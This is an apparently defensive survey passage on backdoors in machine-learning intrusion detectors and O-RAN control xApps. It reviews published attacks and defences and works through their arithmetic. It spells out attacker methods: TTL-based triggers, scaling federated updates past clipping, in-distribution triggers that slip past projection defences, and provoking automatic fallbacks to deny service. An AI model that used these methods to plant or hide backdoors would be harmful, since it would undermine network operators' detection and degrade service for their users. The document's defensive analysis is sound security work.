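*Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bachl, Hartl and colleagues, 2019) tested whether pruning and fine-tuning also work for network traffic. It used two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017, each with more than 2 million flows. The detectors were a neural network with five layers of 512 units and a random forest of 100 trees.

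The trigger uses the time-to-live value (TTL), a number in every packet that each router lowers by one so that lost packets do not circulate forever. Packets in a normal flow usually all arrive with the same TTL. The attacker changes the first packet's TTL by 1. In a flow of ten packets, this raises the standard deviation of the TTL from 0 to 0.3, and the poisoned detector treats such flows as harmless. Only 7 flows in UNSW-NB15 and 965 in CIC-IDS-2017 had any TTL variation in the original data. The backdoor worked on at least 99.8% of triggered flows, and both detectors remained about 99% accurate or better on ordinary traffic.

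They exposed the backdoor with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's answer depends on one feature. For each value w of the feature, a program sets the feature to w in every recorded flow and averages the model's scores:

plot value at w = average score of all flows after setting the feature to w

The neural network's plot for variation in TTL had a deep notch at small values, where the average attack score dropped sharply. An expert would expect a nearly flat line. Bachl and colleagues also used accumulated local effects plots, which add up the model's response to small changes in the feature. These plots use only flows that already have a similar value, so they avoid many feature combinations that never occur in real traffic.

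A strange plot can appear without an attack. The detectors also depended strongly on the average TTL because attack and normal traffic had different TTL values in both datasets, not because anyone had planted that rule. An attacker could still exploit this dependence, so the operator has a reason to remove it.

| Detector | Defence | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Removing inactive neurons | None |
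| Neural network | Fine-tuning on clean data | Slight, after more work than training a new model |
| Neural network | Both | Noticeable only after pruning the first layer, mainly on CIC-IDS-2017 |
| Random forest, UNSW-NB15 | Removing unused leaves | Success fell to nearly zero |
| Random forest, CIC-IDS-2017 | Removing unused leaves | About 30% success remained |

Bachl and colleagues investigated why pruning failed to remove the backdoor from neural networks. They pruned the first layer, the last layer and all layers, counted how often each neuron was active instead of how strongly, and reversed the backdoor so that it made harmless flows look malicious. None of these changes made pruning work. Most neurons' activity correlated moderately with the trigger, which suggests that the same neurons handled both triggered and ordinary flows. Nobody had trained this detector to resist pruning,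 so the sharing evidently arose by itself.

A backdoor is easier to isolate in a decision tree, which sends each flow through a series of comparisons to a leaf that holds the answer. A leaf that no clean flow reaches may exist only for the trigger. One pruning method removed the least-used leaves first and, among equally used ones, those that required the fewest comparisons, because a hand-made rule tends to be short. On UNSW-NB15, the forest remained more than 99% accurate with 90% of its leaves gone, and the method still worked with a validation set 1% of the original size.

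That accuracy figure is weak evidence, because the paper's detection figures imply that only about 3% of the flows in UNSW-NB15 are attacks. An operator who prunes a forest should compare its detection rate before and after pruning. The method fails on CIC-IDS-2017 because some ordinary flows there vary in TTL, so they use the same leaves as the trigger.

Bachl and colleagues recommend that suppliers deliver a validation set with every decision tree or random forest so that the customer can prune it. A dishonest supplier could put triggered flows in that set to protect the leaves it wants to keep, so the operator should prune with its own traffic. The operator should also ask why the model needs each feature, because the backdoor they tested would have been impossible without the TTL.

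### Following a trigger through the network

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to remove the TTL backdoor from a neural detector. The method first identifies the features behind the trigger, then cuts only the connections in the detector that carry it.

The method applies to networks in which each unit outputs either zero or its input sum unchanged. For any one flow, such a network reduces to a weighted sum of the features, so a feature's contribution is its weight for that flow times its value. The method calculates all contributions for flows that the detector classifies as harmless, and groups similar flows with a clustering method that does not need the number of clusters set in advance. It then lists the features whose average contributions differ most between the largest cluster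 and each of the others, and an analyst decides whether the differences make sense.

The test used about 1.9 million simulated flow records and a detector with 121 input features. The trigger was planted in 1% of the data. The first version of the trigger sets the highest TTL in a flow to 66, when clean flows have values from 62 to 64. The second also sets the lowest TTL to 61. In both cases, the comparison ranked the triggered features highest. The program then zeroed the weights from those features that the suspect cluster commonly used.

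| Malicious flows detected | Before, without trigger | Before, with trigger | After, without trigger | After, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature trigger | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two-feature trigger | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |

At least for this kind of trigger, this method achieves the repair that pruning failed to achieve in 2019. It requires no retraining but needs data that contain the trigger, whereas Bachl and colleagues used only clean data. A buyer who receives only the parameters usually has no data containing the trigger.

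The test was also fairly easy. The trigger values never occur in clean flows, so checking for TTL values not seen in clean traffic would have found them too. About 8% of the flows in the clusters carried the trigger, far more than an attacker may need. With the two-feature trigger, 430 of the 3,573 triggered flows still ended up in the main cluster. The percentages in the table are all consistent with a test set of only 231 malicious flows, which would give a 91% rate a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points.

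Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that they used one synthetic dataset, planted the backdoors themselves and did not compare their method with others. They also note that the method cannot distinguish a backdoor from a strong accidental correlation. For a known feature such as the TTL, an operator can more simply retrain the detector without it and see whether detection gets worse.

### A sealed program and its origin

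A partial dependence plot requires only a model's predictions, so an operator can make one even for a program whose internals can't be inspected, provided the program accepts rows of features. Plotting each of 80 features at 50 values over 10,000 recorded flows requires 40 million predictions, which takes 67 minutes at 10,000 predictions a second. Plotting every pair of features in the same detail would take about three months.

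Single-feature plots, like the one-feature search of Spelter and colleagues, can miss triggers that combine features. Suppose a detector ignores an attack only when the TTL varies and the flow also uses a certain port. If 1% of the recorded flows use that port, the average score in the TTL plot can fall by at most 1 percentage point. Separate plots for each port, protocol and type of attack would reveal some of these triggers. For control applications, the acceptance test described in the previous section serves the same purpose, using sequences of inputs.

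None of these checks can certify a model as clean. Høyheim and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work arguing that such a guarantee is impossible. It is therefore worth knowing who produced the model, what data they used, and whether anyone has changed it since.

A digital signature can reveal whether a model file was changed after the developer signed it. The developer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The operator recalculates the fingerprint on delivery and again when the serving host loads the model, and compares it with the signed one each time. Changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, so this check would detect a file altered in transit with a method like InfrectroRL. The signature would still be valid if the developer had trained on poisoned data or planted a backdoor before signing.

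A useful record of a model's origin covers the training data, the feature-extraction and training code, the settings and the finished parameters, and gives a fingerprint and the name of the responsible party for each. If the operator later discovers that a public dataset was poisoned, it can use these records to find every model trained on that dataset, provided the people who wrote them were honest.

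As a stronger check, the operator or a trusted third party can repeat the training from the record. The parameters should match exactly if the software is completely repeatable, but usually they will not, because training involves random choices and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg point out that even an honest trainer returns parameters that differ from the best possible ones. When the parameters don't match, the second model can serve as the reference for Neural Cleanse and the feature plots, but it will reproduce any backdoor already present in the data.

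Every update to software sold as a service produces a new fingerprint, so the contract should let the operator keep running the previous version until it has repeated the tests on the new one.

### One update among ten

Federated learning removes the training data from view altogether. A server sends the shared model to several members, such as home gateways or separate operators. Each member trains the model on its own traffic and returns an update, the list of changes it made to the parameters. For ten members with equal weight, the server calculates

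new model = old model + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀) / 10

A malicious member can train on triggered flows labelled harmless, just as an attacker would with a central dataset, but averaging dilutes the effect. With ten members, an update that would move the model by a distance of 1 towards the backdoor on its own moves the shared model by only 0.1. The member can compensate by multiplying its update by ten, which moves the shared model by the full distance, apart from whatever the other nine members contribute. If the server gives more weight to members with more data, a member can achieve a similar effect by overstating how much data it has.

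The usual defence is clipping, in which the server shortens any update that exceeds a chosen length:

clipped update = update × min(1, limit / length of the update)

With a limit of 1, the server scales the attacker's update from 10 back to 1, and the shared model again moves by 0.1. Clipping slows the attack but does not prevent it. If the honest updates do not reverse the change, one member can still move the model the whole distance by sending the same update for ten rounds, and three colluding members can do so in four.

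An attacker may not even need to control a member. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2020) studies home gateways that learn the normal traffic of connected devices. The attacker takes over some of the devices but none of the gateways. The compromised devices mix small amounts of attack traffic into their normal traffic, and the gateways learn to accept it. In experiments with traffic from 46 devices, the shared detector came to treat the attacker's malicious traffic as normal, and existing defences against poisoned updates failed to prevent this. The malicious traffic itself served as the trigger, so the attacker did not need a separate one.

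Checking whether a member did its calculation correctly does not detect this attack, because the gateway runs genuine software on bad data. Its update also has an ordinary length. The operator would do better to keep suspicious traffic out of local training, for instance by excluding traffic from newly connected devices until the gateway has observed them for a while.

### Honest members that look like attackers

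Many defences compare the members' updates and reject those that differ from the rest, but honest members' updates also differ. Suppose nine gateways serve households and a tenth serves a hospital, whose scanners send large files to an archive every night. The household detectors have learned to treat large uploads at night as possible data theft. The hospital's training lowers the score for such uploads, so its update points in a different direction from the other nine.

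An attacker who plans to steal data at night wants to lower the same score that the hospital's update lowers. In principle, the two updates could be identical, and the server could not then tell them apart by inspecting the updates alone. If the server rejects the hospital's update, the shared detector raises false alarms there every night, but if it accepts the attacker's, every household loses protection against that kind of theft. Taking the median of each parameter instead of the average does not avoid this choice, because the median also largely ignores one member in ten.

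The same problem arises when a new attack reaches one site first. That site's update looks unusual because it contains the information the other sites need most.

Researchers have tested two more elaborate defences on traffic from connected devices and on other data. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2022) groups updates by direction, keeps the majority group, clips those updates and adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. It depends on honest members forming the majority and resembling one another, so it would probably exclude the hospital. To avoid this, *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) estimates from each update how varied the member's training data were, and uses the estimates to judge whole groups of similar updates instead of rejecting everything unusual. It then clips the updates it accepts. A gateway that serves a single type of device might still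 look suspicious, because its data have little variety.

An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to find by altering only redundant neurons instead of the whole model, which leaves the main task almost unaffected. *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* describes such an attack and reports that robust ways of combining updates, differential privacy (which limits and blurs each member's influence) and pruning all failed to give satisfactory protection.

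Recent work on federated intrusion detectors covers both backdoors and ordinary poisoning. In *Mitigating backdoor attacks in Federated Learning based intrusion detection systems*, Zukaib and Cui (2025) propose removing a backdoor by adjusting the weights of the network's neurons. *Adapt-LFA* presents an attack that uses no trigger and instead selects training labels to flip to cause as many errors as possible. The active-paths method of 2026 may not help against federated backdoors, since Høyheim and colleagues warn that a federated server may have no data containing the trigger.

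An operator's most practical response to the hospital problem is to train separate shared models for households, hospitals and factories, so that honest members within each group resemble one another more closely. However, the smaller groups give a malicious member more influence. With five members instead of ten, a clipped update moves the model by a fifth of its length instead of a tenth.

The server can also keep a trusted set of malicious flows and test the shared model with and without each unusual update. If an update reduces detection of night-time data theft, a person can ask the hospital about its backups before accepting the update. This test works only for attacks represented in the trusted set, and only if the server can access individual updates. Some federated systems encrypt updates so that the server can recover only their sum, which protects members' privacy but makes this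 test impossible.

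## Detecting a trigger in operation and acting on the alarm

Tests and inspections before deployment will miss some backdoors, so an operator also needs a way to detect a trigger in live traffic. An operator that buys an xApp as a sealed program cannot read its parameters or retrain it, so it cannot use methods such as Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning. The operator can still check the indicators before they reach the model.

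### Keeping only the normal variation

Uddin and colleagues built ORAN-DEFEND, a program that sits between the indicators and the xApp. It relies on the fact that radio indicators move together. When the signal improves, throughput usually rises and errors fall, so clean readings occupy only a small part of the space of possible readings. The defence has five steps:

1. Run the xApp in a trusted test cell and record its inputs. Each input is a window of 8 indicators over 20 time steps, which makes 160 numbers.
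2. Subtract the average window and find the 20 directions in which the clean windows vary most, using a standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition.
3. In operation, project each new window onto those directions. This keeps the part of the window that the 20 directions can express and discards the rest.
4. Give the xApp the projected window instead of the original.
5. Measure the length of the discarded part, the remainder. Raise an alarm if it exceeds the 99th percentile of the remainders in the clean windows.

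If s is the window, μ the average clean window and U the matrix whose columns are the 20 directions, then

projected window = μ + U Uᵀ (s − μ)

remainder = length of (s − projected window)

For example, suppose two indicators always have the same value in clean readings, so these readings lie along the direction (1, 1), and ignore the average. Projecting a reading (a, b) onto this direction replaces both values with (a + b)/2 and leaves a remainder of |a − b|/√2, so a clean reading of (2, 2) does not change.

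A trigger that adds (1, −1) changes this reading from (2, 2) to (3, 1). The projection restores it to (2, 2), so the xApp never receives the trigger, and the remainder of 1.41 can raise an alarm. A trigger that adds (−2, −2) produces (0, 0), which lies on the line of normal readings. The projection does not change this reading and the remainder is zero, so the trigger reaches the xApp without raising an alarm.

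The projection can also erase true information. If the two indicators are demand and throughput, (3, 1) could describe a congested cell, with high demand and low throughput. The xApp would receive (2, 2), which shows no congestion to act on.

### What the 100% recovery measures

Uddin and colleagues tested the defence on recorded Colosseum data with four attacks: TrojDRL and SleeperNets, both discussed earlier, BadRL and Q-Incept. BadRL poisons only a small share of training steps, those where the policy's estimated value for the target action is furthest below that of the best action. Q-Incept, as Rathbun and colleagues describe it, alters the record of what the policy did by inserting the trigger into earlier observations and replacing actions that earned high returns with the target action. If a good action earned 0.8, for example, the altered record credits the harmful target action with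 0.8, so the reward still looks normal.

The attacked policy has only two actions, nominal and harmful. Its return was about 0.17 in normal operation and fell as low as about −4.7 when the trigger was present. The researchers measured the effect of the defence as

recovery = (return with defence − return under attack) / (normal return − return under attack)

Recovery was 100% for all four attacks, but the researchers had built the triggers to suit the defence. They started with a change that lowers bitrates and raises error rates, then removed the part along the 20 normal directions. The remainder served as the trigger, and it is exactly what the defence's projection deletes. The result confirms that the algebra works, but an attacker has no reason to build a trigger this way.

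The researchers then repeated the test with the whole change as the trigger.

| Attack | Length of the trigger outside the normal directions | Recovery with projection | Recovery with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

Another table in the paper gives 7.5% for SleeperNets with the projection, and the paper does not explain the difference. The lengths in the second column combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so a trigger with 67.4% of its length outside the normal directions still has 74% inside them. This helps explain why removing the outside part did so little. Uddin and colleagues call the outside share the sole predictor of recovery, but four attacks are limited evidence for such a strong claim.

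The alarm also failed for the last three attacks. The chance that a triggered window had a larger remainder than a clean one was between 52% and 62%, where 50% is no better than guessing. With TrojDRL, triggered windows had smaller remainders on average. For example, with two indicators, a slightly noisy clean reading of (2.2, 1.8) has a remainder of 0.28, and a trigger that replaces it with (0, 0) reduces the remainder to zero.

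The paper calls this limit "previously uncharacterized", which is only partly right. Its measurements on network data are new, but ORAN-DEFEND extends a projection defence that Bharti and colleagues published in 2022. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) had already shown, on Atari games, that a trigger within the normal directions can evade that defence. The 2024 paper's alternative defence looks for unusual activity inside the neural network, so it cannot protect a sealed xApp.

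The recovery score also doesn't measure whether a protected xApp can still do its job. The nominal action is always the right one in this test, so a wrapper that ignored the live data and fed the policy the same ordinary window every time would also achieve full recovery. An xApp that chooses among 21 divisions of the radio blocks needs details that the projection might remove, and nobody has measured how much worse its choices would become.

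Most of the measured harm comes from a penalty that the researchers chose. They subtract a constant c from the reward whenever the policy takes the harmful action. With c = 0.12, 50 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties add up to

0.12 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) / (1 − 0.99) = 4.74

The return under attack was −4.91 with this penalty and −0.16 without it, a difference of 4.75. The policy therefore took the harmful action at almost every step, but the return is a poor measure of how badly users would suffer.

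The defence also inherits a mathematical guarantee. Apart from an error term for limited clean data, the return lost is at most

L / (1 − γ)² × √(variance in the discarded directions)

where γ is the discount factor and L limits how fast the policy's output can change with its input. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 10,000 L. Even when the researchers kept 80 directions, the discarded variance was 0.69, which gives a bound of about 8,300 L. Rewards between 0 and 1, as the guarantee assumes, can add up to at most 100. The guarantee is therefore informative only if L is below about 0.012, which means a policy that barely reacts to its input.

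### Autoencoders and a perfect classifier

The autoencoder in the table's last column, trained only on clean windows, compresses each window into 24 numbers and rebuilds it. The xApp receives the rebuilt version. An autoencoder can do better than the projection because it can learn where normal readings stop, while the projection's line continues past them. If clean readings run only from (1, 1) to (3, 3), the projection leaves (0, 0) unchanged, but an autoencoder can return something closer to (1, 1). A trigger made of readings that occur in clean data could still pass.

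An autoencoder might also hide real faults. The trigger in this test consists of low bitrates and high error rates, and a failing radio link produces similar readings. If the autoencoder replaces those readings with healthy ones, the xApp will not respond to the failure. An operator should replay recorded faults through the autoencoder and compare the xApp's decisions with and without it.

Uddin and colleagues also report a neural-network classifier that separated clean from triggered windows perfectly for all four attacks. They cross-validated it, training on some episodes and testing on others. To learn the difference, it must have trained on labelled triggered windows from the same kind of attack. An operator that does not know the trigger has no such windows. Training on three attacks and testing on the fourth would be a fairer test, though still an easy one, because all four degrade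 the indicators in the same way.

The clean data must also be trustworthy. When 10% of the windows used to find the normal directions contained the trigger, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the calculation treated the trigger as normal variation. An operator that regularly recalibrates the defence on live traffic gives an attacker the chance to insert the trigger into the calibration data.

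### Why TrojDRL worked this time

TrojDRL made this policy take the harmful action every time, but its success rate in MalO-RAN was below 1%. Among other differences between the experiments, this policy has two actions, so it tries the target action half the time when it explores at random, compared with about one time in 21 in MalO-RAN. Uddin and colleagues also poisoned every step of half the training episodes, while Lacava and colleagues poisoned at most a quarter of the observations.

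The rewards may matter more. In the two-action experiment, the attacker's bonus replaces the usual penalty for the harmful action. If the bonus is b, the harmful action earns 2b more than the nominal one at a triggered step, so even a small b favours it. In MalO-RAN, as the earlier example showed, the fair division can still earn the higher reward after a small fixed change. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which one decided the outcome.

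### Triggers made of ordinary readings

The weakness of the projection matters more because such triggers are not hard to plant. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) studied "in-distribution" triggers, which occur naturally in the data that a policy sees. They consider these more dangerous because they are easier to activate. An attacker would have to alter the numbers between the sensor and the model to produce an unnatural trigger, whereas phones could produce a natural one with real traffic.

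Ashcraft and colleagues trained policies in four simulated environments, assuming that the attacker controls the training. In the simplest, an agent crosses a grid with squares of lava, and the attacker rewards it for entering the lava when the trigger is present. Poisoned agents entered the lava in 98% of triggered runs and reached the goal in 98% to 99% of ordinary runs. The trigger in that environment multiplied the agent's readings or added a constant to them, so it was not a natural one. Ashcraft and colleagues found natural triggers viable, though these took more effort to build and were harder for the policy to learn. Their detailed results cover only policies that learned the task, so the percentages do not measure how often an attacker would succeed.

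*Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents SpecDRL, an attack that places its trigger in the least sensitive directions of the input and poisons only the most influential time steps. SpecDRL achieved nearly 100% success on 12 Atari games, but the paper reports no tests on network infrastructure. A projection would stop the attack only if clean data also vary little in the trigger's directions.

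A natural trigger can go off by accident, which is a drawback for the attacker. If the pattern occurs in one window in a million and the xApp reads four windows a second, the backdoor activates about once every three days at each base station. An operator that investigates every brief, unexplained loss of service might eventually notice that the same readings preceded each one.

### Watching for triggers found in advance

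Another approach is to search for triggers before deployment and then watch for them in operation. The second part of Plan2Cleanse, the search program described earlier, stores the inputs that caused harm in the simulator, along with the region around each. If a live input falls in one of these regions, the program tries alternative actions in the simulator and uses the one with the highest predicted reward.

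In simulated O-RAN scenarios, Chen and colleagues restored users' data rates to about 95% of the untampered level or better when their search found a trigger, even for backdoors that seldom activate. For those backdoors, 73.5% of searches found at least one trigger, compared with 12.1% for an older method called PolicyCleanse. For backdoors that activate almost every time, both methods found a trigger in about 94% of searches. Chen and colleagues' method reported no triggers in untampered policies.

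Chen and colleagues suggest repeating the search with different random starting points, which should find more triggers. But the success rate varied widely, so repeated searches may still miss some backdoors. The O-RAN version also looks only one step ahead when it chooses a replacement action, so it may miss harm that builds up slowly, such as a growing queue.

Kakani, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms*, tested a defence xApp on an open-source O-RAN testbed. The defence combines a check for unusual sequences of readings, the outputs of several neural networks, and rules based on how sharply a model's output changes when its input changes slightly. A malicious xApp altered the performance indicators while a detection xApp was running. One evasion method cut the detector's accuracy from 92% to 16%, and the defence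 raised it to as much as 84%. Another cut it to about 10%, and the defence raised it to 93%.

These are good results against evasion, but Kakani and colleagues did not test backdoors. Evasion often depends on small changes that push an input across a decision boundary, and several networks may disagree about such an input. But if the networks had all learned a backdoor trigger from the same poisoned data, they would agree about inputs that contain it.

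### How many false alarms to expect

ORAN-DEFEND sets its threshold so that 1% of clean windows exceed it. The indicators in the MalO-RAN dataset arrive every 250 milliseconds. An xApp that scores a window at that rate produces

4 × 86,400 × 0.01 = 3,456 false alarms a day

at a single base station, provided that live traffic resembles the clean data. A network with 100 base stations would get 345,600.

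Almost none of these alarms would come from an attack. Suppose an attacker uses the trigger for 10 seconds a day and the detector catches all 40 affected windows. Then only 40 of the day's 3,496 alarms, or 1.1%, are real.

Many of the false alarms would come in groups because the windows overlap. A single odd reading stays in the window for 20 steps, or 5 seconds, and may raise an alarm at each step. If every odd reading causes 20 alarms, the operator has about 173 separate incidents to look at, or one every eight minutes.

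Raising the threshold requires more clean data. To get one false alarm a day, the operator needs a threshold that only one clean window in 345,600 exceeds. The operator cannot estimate that threshold from the 2,048 clean windows that Uddin and colleagues used by default, and would need at least several days of trusted recordings. The paper reports full recovery with a calibration size of only eight, described in one place as states and in another as episodes. Eight windows would be far too few to set an alarm, because even with the threshold at the largest of the eight remainders, a new clean window has a one-in-nine chance of exceeding it, which would mean 38,400 false alarms a day.

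The operator can also wait for two alarms in a row before acting. If it counts only non-overlapping windows, of which there are 17,280 a day, this reduces false alarms to about 1.7 a day, assuming they are independent. They often won't be, since a football match or a thunderstorm can make readings unusual for hours. Waiting for the second alarm also gives the attacker up to 10 seconds, long enough to starve users and leave a queue that takes much longer to clear.

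### Choosing a response

*Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) proposes pairing each detector in the controller with a mitigation unit that follows a set policy. It makes sense to decide the response in advance because a person cannot review an alarm in the time a control loop allows. The main options are to fall back to a simple rule, revert to an earlier model or isolate the source.

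A simple rule is the quickest fallback. For the allocation xApp, the rule could divide the blocks in proportion to each group's requests. But this rule uses some of the same indicators as the xApp, so an attacker who can falsify requests can manipulate its output too. A fixed division based on past demand needs no live input.

The fixed division will usually be worse than a sound policy's choice. In the earlier example, the groups requested 45, 6 and 5 blocks, and the policy gave the broadband users 39, or 87% of their request. A fixed division into 34, 8 and 8 gives them 76%. The backdoor would give them 3 blocks, or 7%. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, switching helps these users on average when

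p × (76 − 7) > (1 − p) × (87 − 76)

which requires p to be above about 14%. With the 99th-percentile threshold, only 1.1% of alarms were real, so switching on every alarm would do more harm than good. The operator should first reduce the false alarms or look for a second sign of trouble, such as a sudden loss of throughput in one group.

Restoring an earlier model removes the backdoor only if that model predates it. If someone altered the parameters after delivery, the operator can reload the file whose fingerprint it recorded at acceptance. But if the supplier planted the backdoor from the start, every version may contain it. Training a new policy also fails if the backdoor is in the training software, as in Vyas and colleagues' TrojanentRL attack.

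To isolate the source, an operator must know where the trigger entered. Lacava and colleagues describe three routes. An attacker can alter the indicators on the E2 interface, an xApp can alter them before writing them to the shared database, or someone can alter them as the target xApp reads them. The operator can distinguish these routes by recording the indicators where they enter the controller, in the database and at the model's input. If a value changes between two of these points, something in the controller changed it, and the operator can withdraw the responsible xApp's write permission.

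If all three copies agree, any false value came from the base station or the E2 link, and the base station's own log may show which. The log may instead show that the readings are true, in which case phones produced the trigger with real traffic and there is no false report to block. The operator can still limit those phones if it can identify them, but it is safer to stop using the model.

### Setting off the fallback on purpose

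An automatic fallback gives attackers a new way to deny service. They only have to make the readings unusual enough to raise an alarm, which requires neither a backdoor nor knowledge of one. With two indicators and a threshold of 0.5, adding (0.4, −0.4) to a clean reading raises the alarm because it produces a remainder of 0.57.

If the operator switches to the simple rule for 10 minutes after each alarm, one false report every 10 minutes keeps the learned policy out of use all day. That is 144 of the day's 345,600 reports, or 0.04%. Defences against flooding would not detect this because nothing is overloaded. A rogue cell or an xApp with write access to the database could send such reports, and a group of phones might have the same effect by generating strange but genuine traffic.

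A badly set threshold can do this without an attacker. If the 173 incidents a day arrive at random and each starts a new 10-minute period, the share of time spent on the simple rule is

1 − e^(−173 × 10 / 1,440) = 70%

The attacker may also want the system to switch to its fallback. If an intrusion detector falls back on a short list of known attack patterns, someone with a new attack can send odd traffic to disable the learned detector and then attack.

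The operator can limit the damage by applying the fallback only to the affected cell, shortening it, and returning to the model once the readings have been normal for a while. If alarms repeat, the operator should look for their source while the fallback stays on. It should not make the fallback harder to activate, because an attacker could set off several harmless alarms before using a real trigger.

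Above all, the fallback has to be good enough to use for a long time. The operator can check this in the test cell by leaving the simple rule on through the busiest hour and measuring each group's throughput. If the service is acceptable, an attacker gains little by provoking the fallback.

### The cost of mitigation

The projection takes very little computation. Projecting 160 numbers onto 20 directions and back takes 6,400 multiplications, about as many as the allocation xApp needs. This number is the same for every window, so an attacker cannot make the projection slower.

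Plan2Cleanse does extra work only when it detects a trigger. Choosing a replacement action took 26.1 milliseconds on average on a workstation with a graphics processor. Chen and colleagues describe this as well within the near-real-time limits, but it is too slow for a 10-millisecond loop. It would fit easily into a 250-millisecond loop for a single base station, but ten such stations sharing the workstation would make 40 decisions a second, and it could replace only about 38. An attacker who set off the defence at all ten at once could delay decisions, so the operator should include this case in its load tests.

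Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, measured the electricity used by a defence that works during training. The defence divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote, so a poisoned sample can influence only one vote. They used a standard image classifier and the CIFAR-10 photographs, not network data.

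With 15 parts, accuracy stayed around 80%. The attack caused fewer than 1% of its intended errors when at most 15% of the data were poisoned, and 28% when 40% were poisoned. Training 500 models instead of 15 used over 200 watt-hours more, an increase of just over 10%, and accuracy fell to about 50%. The share of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use.

The extra 200 watt-hours applies to a setting that few operators would choose, given its accuracy. Losada and colleagues did not measure the energy needed to train a single undefended model, so how much energy the defence adds compared with having none is unknown. The vote also requires running 15 models for every answer, and the study did not measure the energy for this separately. For a traffic classifier that scores millions of flows a day, running the models could easily use more energy than training them.

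The benefit for a traffic classifier depends on the number of poisoned flows as well as their share. Spelter and colleagues needed to poison five flows in 100,000. Those five flows can reach at most 5 of the 15 models, and the other ten models can outvote the affected ones. With 10 million training flows, the same share is 500 poisoned flows, enough to reach all 15 models.

Losada and colleagues also warn that a defence's energy use can reveal which defence is running, and that an attacker could switch between methods to find the one that uses the most energy. An operator that pays for computing by use should therefore cap spending on its defences and decide beforehand whether the model keeps running without them once the cap is reached.
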